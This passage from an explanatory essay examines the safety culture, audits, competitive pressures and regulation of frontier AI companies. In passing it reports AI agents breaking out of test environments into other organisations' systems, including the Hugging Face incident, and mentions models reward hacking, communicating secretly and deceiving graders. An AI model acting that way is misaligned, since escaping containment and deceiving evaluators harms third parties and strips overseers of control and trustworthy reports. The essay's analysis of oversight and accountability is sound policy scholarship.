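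The comparison holds only if dangerous behaviour gives no earlier sign. Reward hacking, secret communication and attempts to deceive graders have all appeared in models that couldn't take control of anything, so some relevant failures do come early, but it is uncertain whether enough of them do. If recoverable losses of control are ten times as common as irrecoverable ones, the chance that a recoverable one comes first is 10/11, or about 91%. If the two are equally common, the chance is 50%. Nobody knows the real ratio of recoverable to irrecoverable losses, and it probably falls as models become more capable.

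An early failure also helps only if people respond to it and draw a broad enough lesson. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and accepts that future incidents may not resemble it. The first warning of that incident came more than six weeks before the break-in.

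## How do AI companies and governments do on organisational safety?

OpenAI's staff let their tests run for weeks after the first signs of the Hugging Face incident. Whether a company acts on such a warning depends on how seriously its people take safety, whether bad news reaches someone who can stop the work, who checks the company's claims, and how much the company would lose by delaying. The evidence on AI companies is patchy. Most of it comes from documents the companies wrote, people who quit, and outsiders the companies chose to let in.

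### Safety culture on paper

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 paper by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks published by then against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework got 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject and 100% if it covered the subject in an exemplary way. Firm promises earned more than phrases such as "may consider".

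Anthropic came top with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Some of the weakest results concerned the organisation rather than its models:

| What the framework should promise | Highest score | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Practices that build a risk-aware culture | 75% (NVIDIA) | Eight companies at 10% or less |
| A senior executive responsible for risk | 75% (Anthropic) | Eight companies at 0% |
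| Internal audits of risk management | 50% (Microsoft) | Seven companies at 0% |
| A search for unknown kinds of risk | 10% | Nine companies at 0% |
| No interference with outside evaluators' findings | 0% | All twelve companies at 0% |

NVIDIA earned its 75% on risk culture by promising regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger. Anthropic got 50% for compulsory information security training, and xAI got 50% partly for saying it might survey its employees. A company can write down activities like these, but safety culture shows in what people do when no rule applies, so a high score can't establish that a company has a good safety culture. Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as something managers can install like an operating system.

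The scores have other limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A company may do more or less than it promises. xAI, for example, had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. The criteria also reward a company for having a process, even a bad one. SaferAI had helped one of the twelve companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, and G42 came third. Another rating, AI Lab Watch, also gave Google DeepMind 20%, but it gave Meta 5%, compared with 21% from Stelling and colleagues.

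The scores are better evidence of what the companies have not promised. Hardly any framework commits its company to looking for dangers outside a fixed list such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, although dangers outside the list are the most likely to become black swans. In its first framework, OpenAI did provide for a team to look for new categories of risk, and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete. Companies may search without promising to. Anthropic described open-ended testing of this kind in 2022, but an outsider can't tell whether it continued.

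Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best promise any of the twelve had made on each criterion. It would score 54% overall, 75% for governance, where the median was 20%, and 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. Companies have less excuse for weak organisation than for weak risk estimates, because they have known for decades how to appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit, while nobody may yet know how to measure some AI risks well.

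### Resignations and the flow of bad news

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. An Associated Press story carried by ABC7 New York, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He also objected to private companies making such decisions alone.

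Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press, although Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in a personal capacity that Coxon was correct, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

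A month later, David Robinson criticised OpenAI's ordinary way of working. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* he called the company's culture "broken", and he repeated the charge on American public radio (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI uses "iterative deployment", its term for releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Robinson argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the models become more capable (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

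Robinson objects to trial and error for the same reason the US Air Force gave up fly–fix–fly for missiles, which is that learning from failures works only while each failure is tolerable. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports his view that the fast pace of development makes failures more likely. He wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

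Public resignations are a biased sample of employees' views, because people who think their employer is careful rarely say so publicly. Suppose two companies together employ 10,000 people and one in 2,000 leaves in protest each year. The public would hear five alarming accounts a year even if everyone else were content. People also leave for different reasons. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) groups together two departures from February 2026, but Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" but did not say exactly why he was leaving.

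The critics' knowledge therefore matters more than their number. Robinson had seen how OpenAI prepared a dozen launches. Hubinger still worked for Anthropic, so his admission was against his employer's interest. His reply also suggests that the problem differs from the one at NASA before the *Challenger* launch, where managers believed the shuttle was safe. At least some senior people at Anthropic believe the danger is extreme, say so in public and carry on, so bad news is shared there but doesn't determine what the company does.

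Kroll and colleagues argue that an organisation must both permit people to raise concerns and agree beforehand that certain concerns will be decisive, so that nobody has to win the same argument each time. They doubt that appointing an official critic would help by itself, since experiments have found that a devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues see the role as a formality.

Their example of an advance agreement that works is site reliability engineering, which Google and other large internet companies use to keep their services running. Managers give each service an "error budget". A service that must work 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and once it has used up those minutes, the team delays new features. Executives can usually overrule this, but the process deliberately makes that harder, for instance by requiring a written review. But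 an outage costs the company its own money, while most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people. Kroll and colleagues think regulation has to constrain companies where safety conflicts with their interests.

### Independent oversight

The evaluation organisation METR has compared a company's account with its internal data, which no reader of a framework can do. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it understated this acceleration.

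The discrepancy mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress accelerated by AI. Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Outsiders can't tell whether METR's work influenced that decision.

The episode shows both the value of access and its limits. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but it means the public has to take METR's word instead of Anthropic's. This is still an improvement, because METR had less reason to play down the result.

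*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes making such checks routine. Auditors would interview staff and see confidential material, including the inside of models, training methods and records of decisions. They would examine the whole company rather than one product, because an AI system can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. They would check the company against its own framework, among other standards.

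The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At the second, auditors get more access, rely less on the company's statements and look at its risks more broadly. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the top level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at either of the two highest levels, so a company might still be able to mislead its auditors.

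An auditor who depends on a company for fees has a reason to be lenient, much as the Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX did. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and the industry. They also want a separate body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI or insure against its risks and could benefit from such a system, though this doesn't weaken the arguments for outside checks.

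Auditors' expertise is harder to secure than their independence. Barkett and colleagues point out that people learn to evaluate frontier models by building them, so most of the experts work for the companies that need auditing. Requiring a waiting period between working for a company and auditing it would make auditors more independent, but could leave fewer qualified people available.

Anthropic's framework promised an outside review about once a year of whether the company had followed its procedures, but not of whether those procedures kept risk low. Such a review could have passed the Mars Polar Lander's software. Audits can also go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to come with a list of its assumptions and to expire when one of them stops being true.

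### Competitive pressure

Coxon said that researchers who see the hazards keep working because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Companies have written similar reasoning into their policies. Anthropic once promised to halt development if it could not control the risks, but in February 2026 it withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally and published a long explanation. Several companies judge a model's risk partly by comparing it with models competitors have released. If each company follows the least careful one, standards can fall across the industry even though no company set out to lower them.

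Pressure also affects how a company divides its resources. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. The team got only 1 to 2%, according to a *New Yorker* report summarised by Tech Brew.

Anthropic then tested how far one company can slow down. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research aimed at making AI more capable.

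The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7% of the six weeks. A long pause can have such a small effect when a rival is close behind. Suppose the leading company would reach a dangerous capability on day 100 and its closest rival on day 103. If the leader waits 42 days, the capability still arrives on day 103, only three days later than it would have without the pause. The delay would be longer only if the rival waited as well.

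The delay could still be useful, because the estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive and leaves out how well prepared the company is when they do. Six weeks of security work could make theft of a model much less likely, even if the arrival date hardly changes. The delay also shows that a leading company can wait for a while, even after withdrawing its promise to pause. Its practice here was more cautious than its written commitment, which someone scoring only the company's documents would have missed.

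### Regulation

A company loses much less by waiting when the same rule binds all its competitors. The strongest such rules in force are European. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to The Next Web. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion.

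Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the law doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research. If they are right, European regulators lack power over the stage of development at which these accidents happened.

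California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers the models they use internally, and it allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. The law also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a framework with few specific commitments is harder to violate. The EU's Code of Practice partly avoids this by setting out what a framework must contain for companies that use the code to show they comply with EU law.

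Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes the original FRONTIER Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House, as essentially a national version of state laws such as California's. It would have required frameworks, reports on models and on their internal use, and reports of incidents. By early December 2026 Congress had three major proposals before it, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026):

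| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to others |

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. The MONITOR Act would put the burden of proof on the company that wants to release a model. Under the SAFE AI Act, the people checking the work inside the company would answer to the government, unlike those on the 737 MAX. The act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

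Meanwhile, the federal government has relied on promises. InternetUA, citing a TechCrunch report, says AI company leaders met President Trump around the end of September and signed a non-binding pledge to adopt more safeguards. Such a pledge does little to reduce competitive pressure, because a company that keeps it can still fall behind one that doesn't.

### Are AI companies normalising deviance?

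Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are already drifting as NASA and Boeing did. They look for four conditions that tend to accompany the normalisation of deviance. *Production pressure* makes people who want caution prove their case. *False assurance* is taking a lack of disasters as evidence of safety. *Structural secrecy* means that the division of work keeps warnings from decision-makers. The fourth condition is the *erosion of independent oversight*.

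The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others. Companies openly discuss the pressure to compete, and they still write, run and enforce most of their own safety tests. The evidence for structural secrecy is less clear. OpenAI's leaders failed to grasp what staff had seen before the Hugging Face break-in, but Hubinger's remarks suggest that Anthropic's problem is not ignorance of the danger.

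A run of successful launches can give any company false assurance. Twelve launches without a catastrophe are still consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a 22% chance of catastrophe per launch, since 0.78¹² is about 0.05. Even this calculation assumes the models are equally dangerous, whereas each new one is usually more capable. Barkett and colleagues therefore want fresh evidence of safety for every generation, and want companies to advance a staged release only when that evidence supports it.

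They acknowledge that the comparison has limits. The most serious is that a drift towards disaster can be fully documented only after the disaster. A drifting company would have resignations and rewritten policies, but so might a company that is learning under difficult conditions. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in every industry it examined. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the review collected studies that had applied the concept.

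Warning signs are also harder to recognise in a language model than in an O-ring. Engineers can measure how much rubber has burned away, while AI developers often can't tell an alarming result from ordinary odd behaviour. Barkett and colleagues think this makes the danger worse, because people can't correct a problem they can't see. It also makes their claim harder to establish, since researchers must identify an anomaly before they can show that a company has learned to accept it.

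Deviance also requires a standard to deviate from. NASA had one for its O-rings, but AI has few settled standards. Barkett and colleagues say that common industry practice becomes the baseline. A company that was never careful has not drifted, though it may be just as dangerous as one that has. The comparison with NASA works best where a company has set its own standard and then lowered it.

Barkett and colleagues also acknowledge that people in AI know far more about these risks than people at NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. They reply that awareness doesn't help if the pressures stay the same, which fits Coxon's account, but they admit that this is easier to assert than to check. Another limit they acknowledge is that they treat companies and governments alike, although a state AI programme faces different incentives from a business.

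Their proposed test is to see whether safety rules change in response to new safety information or to competition. Some recent changes give a rough first look:

| Change | Direction | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|
| xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several promises and dropped outside testing of its safeguards (2025) | Looser | No clear justification |
| Google DeepMind removed numbers from some of its danger thresholds | Looser | No clear justification |
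| Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone (2026) | Looser | Published at length |
| OpenAI extended monitoring and made it easier to stop tests after the Hugging Face incident (2026) | Tighter | Published incident report |

The four cases lean towards drift, but they are far too few to establish it. If each change were equally likely to be looser or stricter, at least three of the four would be looser 31% of the time. The cases are not a random sample, and OpenAI's change concerned its practices rather than its framework. A looser rule can also be a better one, if the company has learned that the original was badly designed. The test requires matching a large set of revisions to the dates of rivals' launches and of safety findings, which nobody has yet done. For now, the evidence shows that AI companies work under conditions in which other organisations have drifted, and that some have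 loosened their promises, but not that they have come to accept dangers they once considered unacceptable.

### What is safety work for?

Kroll and colleagues agree with much of Barkett and colleagues' diagnosis but object to how many researchers talk about AI risk. They reject questions that treat risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, or that concern inventions that don't exist yet, especially when these questions draw attention away from systems already in use. They also criticise researchers, including Hendrycks and colleagues in a 2021 paper, for treating AI as so new that safety has to start from scratch.

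One of their examples is a program that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. It used patients' medical costs as a measure of how ill they were. Because of inequalities in American health care, Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated their needs. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped. Greater accuracy can even do harm, as when better face recognition makes surveillance more effective. Kroll and colleagues conclude that nobody can call a model safe without looking at who uses it, for what purpose and on whom.

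Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 paper borrows heavily from safety science in older industries, so the charge of starting from scratch doesn't fit it. They use this material to argue for reducing the risk of human extinction. The dispute is therefore less about the lessons of safety science than about which harms they should be used to prevent.

Safety science alone can't settle which losses to prevent. Analysts who use Leveson's method can list extinction, unfair medical care, or both as losses. Kroll and colleagues argue that the public should have a say in this choice, and they give priority to harms that people suffer now, especially people in marginalised groups.

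Part of the disagreement is about numbers. With about 8 billion people alive, a one in 8 million chance of extinction carries the same expected loss as 1,000 certain deaths. Anyone who accepts this arithmetic and believes the chance is anywhere near Hubinger's 10% will put extinction far ahead of every other harm. But Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement that nobody can test, and Kroll and colleagues follow Leveson in regarding such probabilities as unknowable. Their scepticism is a good reason to distrust precise estimates, but it doesn't show that the chance is small enough to ignore.

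They are also more convincing about present systems than about future ones. If safety depends on how people use a system, an unbuilt system is hard to analyse. Yet engineers founded system safety to study missiles before they went into service, and Mylius's analysis of a hypothetical AI company anticipated some of what later happened at OpenAI. Waiting until a dangerous system is in use would give up the method's main advantage over accident investigation.

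Kroll and colleagues could cite the Hugging Face incident as a failure of the system around the agents, and researchers who worry about extinction could cite what the agents themselves did. Both groups would support protection for staff who report dangers and outside inspectors with real power. They would disagree about funding research into whether a model hides its intentions. Those worried about extinction see this as one of the most urgent questions in the field, while Kroll and colleagues would first ask for evidence that the answer makes some system in use safer.
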